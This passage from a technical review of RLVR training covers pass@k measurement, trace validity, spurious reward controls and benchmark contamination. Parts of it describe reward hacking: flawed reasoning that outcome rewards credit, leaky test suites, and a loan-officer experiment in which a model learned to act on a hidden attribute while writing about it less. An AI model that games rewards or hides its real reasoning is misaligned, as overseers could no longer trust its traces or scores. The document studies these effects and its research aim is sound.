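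Rewarding bad work doesn't always make it more common, either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on code, meaning the researchers recorded their plan before collecting results. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, using two rewards and keeping everything else the same. One reward relied on tests that some wrong programs pass, but those programs did not become more common over 400 training steps. They may have been too rare for training to reinforce them much, or 400 steps may have been too few. The paper's claims don't extend to longer training or larger models.

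### When every answer in the group is right

When a model gets all its attempts at a problem right, every attempt earns a reward of 1. None is above or below average, so GRPO can't distinguish valid traces from invalid ones. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that rewards vary within the group, and some training recipes drop groups in which every attempt is correct.

The training signal starts to disappear before the model is perfect. If each attempt has a 99% chance of being right, about 85% of groups of 16 will contain no wrong answer and so give no signal. In a group with 15 right answers and one wrong one, each right answer has an advantage of +0.26, whatever is in its trace. Training on a problem therefore does almost nothing to discourage a shortcut that works nearly every time on it. Training on other problems may still weaken the shortcut if it fails there.

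Wen and colleagues observed something like this when they repeated a published training recipe on Qwen2.5-32B. They classed a question as easy if the base model got it right at least once in 64 attempts. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly nearly every time, but their grading model still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of the right answers. The average share of valid traces was still rising, so some of the pressure remained. Wen and colleagues describe improving that share as slow and difficult and call for ways to speed it up.

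### Problems that models fail to learn despite right answers

The theorem is also of little use when *p* is close to zero, since training can't reinforce valid traces that the model hardly ever writes. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied problems where this may be happening. They trained three small models on mathematics with GRPO and looked at the problems that each model initially got right less than 10% of the time. They called a problem "unlearnable" if the model found a right answer at least once during training but its success rate was still below 10% at the end. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and kept only the problems that came out the same way every time.

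| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | Never rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The percentages are shares of the initially hard problems. The last column includes any problem that went unrewarded in at least one of the three runs. Roughly half of the consistently classified problems on which the models earned rewards remained unlearnable.

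Chen, He and Zhao then had GPT-5-mini score the traces that ended in right answers, from 0 to 5, on 100 problems from each group. Before training, the smallest model's traces were already worse on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones. The gap widened during training because the traces on learnable problems improved a great deal, while many of those on unlearnable problems stayed poor.

In one of their examples, the task is to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. The region has a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, so its volume is 32. The model instead described a square with some negative coordinates, gave its area as 256, and multiplied by an irrelevant 1/8 to get 32. An outcome reward gives this attempt full credit.

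A shortage of right answers doesn't seem to explain the failure. When the researchers gave every problem one right and seven wrong attempts, reusing earlier right answers where necessary, the gap between the two groups remained. Relaxing the limits that GRPO places on each update made no difference either. They also compared how right answers to different problems would change the model's parameters. The changes for unlearnable problems had little in common with those for other problems, so progress on the others was unlikely to help with the unlearnable ones. Chen, He and Zhao conclude that the model represents these problems badly from the start and that reinforcement learning can't easily repair this.

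That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, all the problems were mathematical, and the difficulty of the problems could have caused the poor traces rather than the reverse. The flawed traces also didn't become successful shortcuts, since by definition the model still failed these problems more than 90% of the time. So the study gives good evidence that rewarding right answers can fail to improve reasoning, but not that it makes flawed reasoning more common.

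### Useless text that nothing removes

A trace can also contain steps that are neither wrong nor useful. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) treats RLVR as weighted imitation, in which the model learns to copy its successful attempts, including any useless sentences, and to avoid its unsuccessful ones.

The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* compares such sentences to vestigial organs. A phrase may spread because it often appeared alongside right answers early in training. The model may later learn to get the answer without the phrase, but keeping it doesn't lower the reward, so the reward doesn't push the model to drop it. A trace might even state the real reason for an answer although the model didn't use the trace to reach it.

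The post's main evidence comes from a loan-application experiment in *Do models say what they learn?* A model plays a loan officer, writes an analysis and then recommends approval or rejection. The reward follows a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. After training, the model's recommendations matched the rule 99.5% of the time. When the model had to answer without writing an analysis, its recommendations matched the rule 73.6% of the time under the original prompt and 81.3% under a prompt that asked only for a recommendation.

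The post concludes that the model mostly doesn't need its analysis, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. But a model choosing at random between approval and rejection would match the rule about half the time if the two were equally common. On that assumption, the model kept only about 48% to 63% of its margin over chance. It may have relied on its analysis for a good part of that margin, and this test can't separate the effect of losing the analysis from the effect of the unfamiliar format.

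In the same experiment, training tended to make the model mention an attribute more often if mentioning it had originally gone with right answers, and less often if it had gone with wrong ones. For example, a model that mentions an applicant's income will usually favour people with higher incomes. If the hidden rule is to approve only people whose expenses exceed their income, reasoning that mentions income will tend to earn less reward. The model can then learn to use income while writing about it less. Researchers can predict these changes before training by measuring how often mentioning each attribute goes with a right answer.

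A commenter objected that a penalty on length would probably remove most of the useless text. The post's author agreed, but warned that it might also encourage models to hide information in fewer words. The commenter said DeepSeek-R1 had no such penalty, which would help explain its long traces. Anyone predicting how much useless text a model will keep therefore needs to know whether its training penalised length as well as wrong answers.

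## Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers need to measure a model's reasoning before and after training to find out how a reward affects it. If most of a trained model's right answers have valid traces, the reward may have raised that share, or the share may have been just as high in the base model.

The two models need the same problems, the same number of attempts and the same limit on response length. Even then, the result can depend on the number of attempts. A trained model usually does much better than its base model on the first attempt, but the base model may catch up over hundreds of attempts.

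### Counting success over many attempts

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts has a correct final answer. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a large k also gives credit for problems that the model solves only occasionally. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c attempts with right answers. They then calculate how likely it is that k attempts picked at random from the n would all be wrong, and subtract that from 1:

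pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The benchmark score is the average over its problems.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and 4 have the right answer. Pass@10 is 1 − C(96, 10) / C(100, 10), or about 35%. Now suppose only one of those four attempts has a valid trace. If an attempt needs a valid trace to count as correct, the number of correct attempts falls to 1 and the same formula gives 10%.

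### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether RLVR lets models solve problems they could not solve before. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, to public versions of the same models trained with GRPO and rewarded only for correct answers. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME competition. The largest k was 1,024 on AIME and AMC23, another set of competition problems, and 128 on most of the others.

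Both models in a pair got the same prompt, sampling settings and limit of 16,384 tokens per attempt. The prompt contained no worked examples, since these might have improved the base model's reasoning. Without them, the base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses. Chan and colleagues described this instruction-following confound, which makes pass@1 a poor measure of what a base model can do. A large k reduces the problem because the model only has to attempt the task properly once.

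The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models' scores rose faster as k increased and eventually passed theirs on every benchmark. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming and in mathematics with images, although the starting models in those tests were already fine-tuned.

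They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition-level problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came early, while pass@256 kept falling.

The trained models also solved few problems that their base models did not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions were about as probable under the base model as the solutions the base model tends to write.

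Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes successful solutions the base model already had more likely but adds no new ones. By contrast, a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces scored higher than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues infer that a stronger teacher can supply new patterns of reasoning, which the RLVR they studied did not do.

Some of the paper's own results are less clear-cut. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, three of the trained models matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the 821 test problems. On MATH500, all six beat it by 0.2 to 1.2 points. It is also generous to say that the base model "already had" a solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts. If training makes that solution appear half the time, pass@1 on that problem rises from 0.1% to 50%, which makes the model far more useful, while pass@1024 rises only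 from about 64% to nearly 100%.

### How much of the catching up is guessing

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer without solving the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who picks one at random has a 0.1% chance of being right, but over 1,024 independent guesses the chance of at least one success is

1 − (999/1000)^1024 ≈ 64%

A program that can't do any mathematics and guesses uniformly at random would pass about 64% of AIME problems at k = 1,024. Models don't guess uniformly, so this figure doesn't estimate how often they guess. But it means a high pass@1024 on AIME is weak evidence of reasoning.

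Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) reported an extreme case in *Beyond Pass@k*. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached a pass@k of 100% within 8,192 attempts on probability problems whose test set had only 30 different answers.

Guessing tends to help base models more, because their answers vary more. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) sampled 256 attempts per problem from a small mathematics model. The base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers per problem, while versions trained with GRPO gave 4.0 to 4.4.

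Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the traces behind the rarest successes, on problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model and the trained model each solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed the problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any working. The base model solved seven of the hardest remaining problems and had a valid trace for five of the six they could judge. The trained model solved six and had a valid trace for four.

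These checks make it unlikely that guessing alone explains the results, though the AIME check covers very few problems. The programming results support the same conclusion, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Dragoi and colleagues suggest a different measure, Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They averaged it over five mathematical tasks whose test problems differed from the training problems. At τ = 0.2, the starting model covered 14.9% of problems and the GRPO-trained model covered 22.7%. At τ = 0.8, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%. A high threshold excludes most lucky guesses, but it also excludes hard problems that a model solves properly once in a hundred attempts. No threshold excludes problems that a model reliably gets right by using a shortcut.

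### Requiring a valid trace as well

Wen and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that rewarding answers will favour valid traces, address guessing more directly. Their measure, *CoT-Pass@K*, counts an attempt only if it has both a right answer and a valid trace. If d of the n attempts qualify,

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − d, K) / C(n, K)

This is the calculation that gave 10% instead of 35% above.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it using a variant of GRPO. A smaller reasoning model graded every trace three times. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained model as K grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data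 ended.

The stricter measure excludes solutions like the one the base model gave to a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square and put the intersection of its diagonals on the curve, although the problem places that point at the origin. It still got the right answer, 480.

The other three benchmarks showed no clear gain. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model already produced valid solutions within a few attempts, perhaps because the problems were easy for it or because it had seen them in pretraining. On Minerva, the trained model did no better than the base model. Wen and colleagues attribute this to training it only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

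The favourable result therefore rests on one pair of models, 60 AIME problems and a grading model that sometimes makes mistakes. It also fits poorly with the manual checks by Yue and colleagues. At K = 1,024, both groups are testing whether the base model ever writes a valid solution. Yue and colleagues found that it did for most of the hard AIME problems they checked, while Wen and colleagues found a substantial gap. But Yue and colleagues read a 7-billion-parameter model's traces themselves, while Wen and colleagues used a model to grade the traces of a 32-billion-parameter model. It would help if people graded a sample of the larger model's traces.

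### Whether the curves really cross

Most of this debate takes for granted that the two models' pass@k curves cross. Yang points out that pass@k values at neighbouring k come from the same attempts. If the trained model's curve is lower at every k from 60 to 128, those results therefore amount to little more than one confirmation of the crossing, rather than dozens.

Yang therefore calculates the difference between the models on each problem and puts a confidence band around the whole difference curve. A crossing counts only if the entire band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k. Yang tested nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with limits of roughly 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per attempt. Only one model met this standard, and only by a narrow margin. It no longer met it after a correction for running several tests.

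The token limit alone can change the result. An attempt that runs out of tokens counts as wrong, and base models tend to run out more often, so a short limit can understate what they can do. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of the base model's attempts but only 12.2% of the trained model's, and the curves didn't cross. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, those figures fell to 5.6% and 0.4%, and the curves crossed.

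Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model, starting between k = 11 and k = 63. Two with 7 billion parameters had not clearly fallen behind theirs by k = 128. The base models had already learned from R1's traces, so these results show the effect of further training rather than training from scratch.

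In both models that crossed, the loss came from 33 of the 1,060 problems. The base model solved each of these at least once in 128 attempts, and the trained model never did. The trained model usually finished its attempts, but kept giving the same wrong answer. Without those problems, the crossings disappeared. Most other hard problems became easier, so the training did not worsen performance on hard problems in general.

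Because the result depends on so few problems, adding problems helps more than adding attempts at each one. For one comparison with about a million attempts in total, Yang estimates an 88% chance of detecting the loss with 4,000 problems, but only 49% with 1,000 problems and four times as many attempts at each.

### Training that reaches new problems

Ordinary RLVR has trouble with problems that the model almost never solves. A GRPO group gives no training signal when its attempts are all wrong or all right. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that if a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92.3% of groups of eight attempts will contain no correct answer. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the model and may make correct solutions to the hard ones even rarer.

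Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, try to get around this in three stages:

1. Sample up to 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones that the model solves rarely or never.
2. Fine-tune the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems hard enough to teach something new but easy enough to produce some right answers.

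They repeated the cycle three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, some of them already instruction-tuned, and then tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, the starting model failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts in 538 cases. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these, but they also lost 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

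This is good evidence that some training lets a model solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because the gain may have come from the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a teacher extends the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues compare the starting model, ordinary RLVR and the full curriculum, so their results don't separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of the later reinforcement learning. They also score only the model's answers, not the reasoning behind them.

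Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used to grade traces, got 15.2% on MATH500 at pass@1. If its attempts ran out of tokens or failed on format, part of the gain may come from learning to finish properly. The problem counts are hard to reconcile with the percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the benchmark scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the count is 86. Ordinary RLVR sometimes did well. On AIME 2025, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, while the curriculum reached 33.3%.

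Other 2026 results vary with the task and the method. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. Reinforcement learning raised pass@256 from 85.7%, for the fine-tuned model it started from, to 96.3%. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 33 problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. *INFUSER* (2026) reports that a self-trained model outscored its base model on four mathematics benchmarks at every k up to 128, but on BBEH, a test of general reasoning, the two models' curves crossed at k = 4.

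Yang ran a more controlled comparison, training several copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and testing them on 3,000 new problems with k up to 4,096. The four copies trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around k = 200. At k = 4,096, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model. A copy trained on reference solutions, without reinforcement learning, solved 24 more than the base model. All these runs were short, with at most 132 updates, so longer training might give a different result.

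*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the losses. It treats training as moving probability between solution strategies that many problems share, so strengthening one strategy weakens others that some problems need. On this account, the same shift in probability that improves results at k = 1 worsens them at large k. The *AuXSpec* result suggests that the losses at large k can be very small in practice, at least when the starting model has been fine-tuned for the task.

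### Why valid traces can seem to become rarer

Counting how many problems a model solves doesn't show whether its traces improved. Comparing the share of right answers that have valid traces before and after training can also mislead, because training changes which problems the model gets right, so the two shares may describe different problems.

Suppose a base model solves 50 out of 100 problems, and 90% of its solutions have valid traces. After training, it solves the same 50, still with valid traces for 90% of them. It also solves 40 harder problems, with valid traces for 40% of them.

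| Problems | Solved before | Valid before | Solved after | Valid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 50 | 45 (90%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Harder | 0 | – | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| All solved | 50 | 45 (90%) | 90 | 61 (68%) |

The share of valid traces falls from 90% to 68%, even though nothing got worse. The model now solves 61 problems with valid reasoning, up from 45. The same error can also make a model appear to improve. If training had instead made the model stop solving the 40 harder problems, the share would have risen from 68% to 90% without any trace improving.

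A model's total score can stay about the same after training even when the set of problems it solves changes. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) compares a small Qwen mathematics model before and after GRPO, with 256 attempts at each problem. On average over five benchmarks, the base model solved 64.0% of the problems and the trained model solved 63.1%, but 6.3% were solved only by the base model and 5.4% only by the trained model.

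The same error can arise within a single problem. Suppose a base model gets 10 of 100 attempts right, 9 of them with valid traces, and the trained model gets 60 right, 45 with valid traces. The share of right answers with valid traces drops from 90% to 75%, while their number rises fivefold.

To follow validity during training, Wen and colleagues calculate, for each question, the share of right answers that have valid traces, then average over questions. This share is undefined for a question with no right answers. The base model failed their hard questions in all 64 attempts, so those questions have no share from before training to compare with. CoT-Pass@K avoids this because its denominator includes every attempt at every problem.

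### Fixed problems and separate groups

The simplest remedy is to choose the problems before training and keep all of them in both calculations, including those that a model never solves. Calculated this way, the share of problems solved with valid reasoning in the example above rises from 45% to 61%. Using only the problems that both models solved also compares them on the same problems, but it leaves out every problem that the model began or stopped solving after training.

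Researchers can also stratify, dividing the problems into groups by difficulty and comparing the models within each group. The apparent decline disappears when the problems are grouped this way, as in the table above. Zhou uses four groups, based on how often the base model succeeds in a single attempt: more than 60% of the time, 10% to 60%, roughly 0.2% to 10%, and less than that. Zhou expects most of the losses at large k to fall in the 0.2% to 10% group, where the base model has rare successes that training can eliminate.

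Sorting the problems and measuring the result require separate sets of attempts. If a base model solves each problem in a set 0.5% of the time, then with 256 attempts at each, it will solve about 72% of them at least once. If researchers keep only those problems and reuse the same attempts, the base model's pass@256 is 100% by construction. An equally good trained model would score about 72% on fresh attempts and seem to have lost the ability to solve more than a quarter of the problems. Zhou avoids this by sorting the problems with a separate set of base-model attempts.

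Training can have very different effects on problems that a model initially solved equally often. In Yang's data, one base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. A group average would hide this difference, so the counts for each problem are worth publishing as well.

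## Changing the reward to see what the reward contributed

A model's score can rise after training for reasons that have little to do with right answers. The model may have adapted to the prompt, or learned to put its answer where the checking program looks for it. To find out how much rewarding right answers contributed, researchers can train a second copy of the model with a reward that carries no information about correctness. If that copy improves just as much, the first copy's gain is not evidence that it learned from right answers.

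The first copy may have learned from them anyway, because two kinds of training can raise a score by the same amount in different ways. But the score would give us no reason to think it had.

### Five versions of the same experiment

A full set of controls has five versions of the experiment, called arms, which differ in what they reward on Maya's problem (the right answer is 19).

| Arm | What earns the reward | What to compare it with | What the difference isolates |
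|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt, no training | Nothing | The untrained model with its ordinary prompt | What better prompting achieves by itself |
| Format reward | Any answer in the required box, even 14 | Best prompt, no training | Practice at presenting an answer |
| Random reward | Any attempt that wins a coin toss | Best prompt, no training | Side effects of the training procedure |
| Wrong-label reward | 18, a mistake the model often makes | Random reward | Pressure to give a particular plausible answer |
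| True reward | 19 | The best of the other arms | Information about which answers are right |

Training a model to answer without a trace is another useful control, but it tests the trace rather than the reward.

In theory, the random reward should do nothing, because a coin toss pays valid and invalid traces equally. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) makes a similar prediction for unreliable checkers, based on one quantity:

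J = (share of right answers rewarded) − (share of wrong answers rewarded)

Accuracy should rise if J is positive, stay the same if J is zero and fall if J is negative. A coin-toss reward has a J of zero. A wrong-label reward has a negative J because it rewards some wrong answers and no right ones. In the paper's experiments on programming tasks, with artificial errors in the checker, accuracy switched between rising and falling at J = 0, as predicted.

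### A model that improved with almost any reward

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) got a very different result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps under each reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The figures below are from the paper's 12 June 2025 version, and other versions differ slightly. Before this training, the model scored 49.4%.

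| Reward | Gain in points | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Agreement with the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| True reward on a single training problem | 26.0 | 75.4% |
| Wrong-label reward | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random reward | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format reward | 13.8 | 63.2% |

The coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from the true reward. Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of attempts at random also raised the score by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. When no attempt earned a reward, the score didn't change.

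Other model families behaved more as the theory predicts. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0% and gained 15.5 points from the true reward, but with the spurious rewards its score stayed roughly flat or fell. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also gained only from rewards that carried some real information. Someone who tested only Qwen could easily conclude that any new reward they invented was a success.

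The effect of each reward also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, the random and wrong-label rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and the true reward raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, the true reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

For the wrong-label arm, Shao and colleagues took the model's most common answer to each training problem and kept only the problems where that answer was wrong. This arm therefore trained on different, and probably harder, problems than the true-reward arm. A better design would also train with the true reward on the same subset.

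### How a coin toss could help

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to what they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its solutions and predicts the output, although it cannot run the code. Before training, it did this on 65% of the problems and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with random rewards, it wrote code up to 95.6% of the time.

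Making the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" produced part of the improvement without any training, raising its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so using Python helps only models that are already good at it.

Writing code can't fully explain the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing the word "python", the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-label reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. They suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so rewarding a match still rewards mostly correct work. A response also needs an answer that the checker can find to match a label, so the wrong-label reward is partly a format reward.

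Random rewards need a further explanation, because they penalise code as often as they reward it. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, which GRPO uses to limit how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, often to 20% in either direction. Past that limit, rewards no longer raise a probability that has already risen, and penalties no longer lower one that has already fallen. Under random rewards, the remaining updates cancel out within the limits, but outside them they pull the probability back towards its old value.

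*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why clipping favours tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping pulls it back from both sides. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never reaches the upper limit, and clipping only pulls it up. Over many updates, the model does more of what it already tended to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes writing code.

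When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance over 650 steps, although some runs improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) disputes their account. It agrees that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable, but finds that this alone doesn't improve performance. It proposes instead that random rewards harm a more accurate model less because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

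### Starting scores that were too low

A simpler explanation for much of the gain is that the untrained model could have scored higher all along. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) audited seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the scores each paper reported for its untrained models with those in the models' official releases or in a standardised evaluation. Most of the papers had substantially understated these scores, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when tested properly.

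The causes were mundane. Some papers used an unsuitable prompt or answer format, or a program that failed to find the answer in the response. Others used poor sampling settings, cut responses short, or left out worked examples that would have shown the model how to present its answer.

Wu and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its official chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Without the template it scored 72.2%, slightly above the 70.8% that Shao and colleagues reported after training with random rewards and 6.3 points below their result with the true reward. The two groups' settings weren't identical, so these differences are approximate. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by Shao's group, reports that a prompt irrelevant to the task raised the untrained model's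 score by 19.4 points.

Low starting scores also help explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B was unusual. The template lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by only 4.8 points and that of the instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model by only 1.4. Adapting to the template could therefore recover few points for either model, and spurious rewards didn't improve either one much.

One limitation of the audit by Chandak and colleagues is that it mostly compares better starting scores with the trained scores that the papers had already published. A better prompt might also raise the trained model's score, in which case some of the gain would remain. Chandak and colleagues accept that some of these comparisons aren't fully fair, but argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt, which requires no training. That is a reasonable minimum, but to measure the gain itself,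 researchers need to test both models under the same good settings.

### Benchmark problems the model had seen before

Wu and colleagues also suspected that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500 during pretraining. To check, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6%, even though the prompt hadn't stated the whole question. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, these figures fell to 0% and 2%.

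Llama3.1-8B completed only 3.8% of the MATH-500 problems and answered 2.4%. The 2.4% means little, because Wu and colleagues report in the extended version of the paper that Llama answered only 1.6% even when given the whole problem. But Qwen2.5's exact completions are strong evidence that it had seen many of these problems, since it's hard to see how else it could so often guess the missing words.

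This doesn't show that memory caused the gain from random rewards. To test whether it did, Wu and colleagues needed problems no model could have seen, so they wrote a program to generate RandomCalculation, a collection of arithmetic expressions built from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five operations each and tested it on 300 more, then did the same with ten operations.

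Many answers were long decimals, which the model rarely got exactly right. The true reward therefore gave partial credit. If the model answers *a* and the right answer is *b*, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

The paper adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. If the right answer is 100, an answer of 100.4 gets a reward of about 0.80.

With this reward the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random and wrong-label rewards gave small, unstable improvements on the five-step problems, which mostly disappeared on the ten-step ones. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance, as *Rate or Fate?* predicts.

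Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's general strength in mathematics, was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment does not rule out mathematical strength as the main cause. Besides being fresh, RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 because it tests only arithmetic and its true reward gives partial credit. Random rewards may have failed there because habits such as writing code help less with arithmetic. The effects of contamination and prompting are also hard to separate, because the model's 72.2% score without its template may include remembered answers.

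### Random rewards on new problems

The more recent *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from random rewards on newly generated synthetic word problems in the style of GSM8K. The researchers trained checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo-2-7B from different points before any post-training.

A checkpoint from the end of general pretraining gained an average of 79.5 points from the true reward but only 4.3 from random rewards. The next checkpoint came shortly after the developers switched to a higher-quality, more task-focused mix of data. It gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards, starting from 13.5%. Memorised problems can't fully explain this gain because the problems were new.

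Results varied widely around the average. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four contributed little to it. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. A single control run could therefore have shown a large gain, little change, or a loss.

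Mao and colleagues then replaced the training questions with random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and the required answer format. With random rewards, one run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

So the instruction and format were enough to bring out an ability the model already had. Mao and colleagues call this the model's "dormant capability", but acknowledge that the mechanism may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers. Either way, a large gain on fresh problems doesn't prove that a model learned from right answers, so tests on clean problems also need a random-reward arm.

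### Making the arms comparable

A control is useful only if it differs from the true-reward arm in nothing but the reward. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a minimum standard for reporting gains from RLVR. They retested published models under common settings, averaging scores over 32 attempts per problem. Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9% on AIME 2024, compared with a published 46.7%, while DAPO-Qwen-32B scored slightly higher than its published result. Some of the gaps, they note, reflect different ways of calculating the score, which is also a reason not to compare published scores directly.

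Their standard doesn't mention control rewards, but it adapts to them easily:

1. Give every arm the same prompt, sampling settings, token limit and number of attempts, and show how accuracy changes with the number of attempts (pass@k is one way to do this).
2. Use at least three random seeds and report the spread. On AIME, Tu and colleagues find that seeds and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points.
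3. Count the questions that each model doesn't attempt, and compare accuracy on those that both models do.
4. Screen each benchmark for contamination, for example with partial prompts, and include at least one benchmark that passes.

The third item matters because training can make a model answer more often without making it more accurate. On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no usable answer to 2,492, while a similar model trained with reinforcement learning gave no usable answer to only 63. On the questions that both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%.

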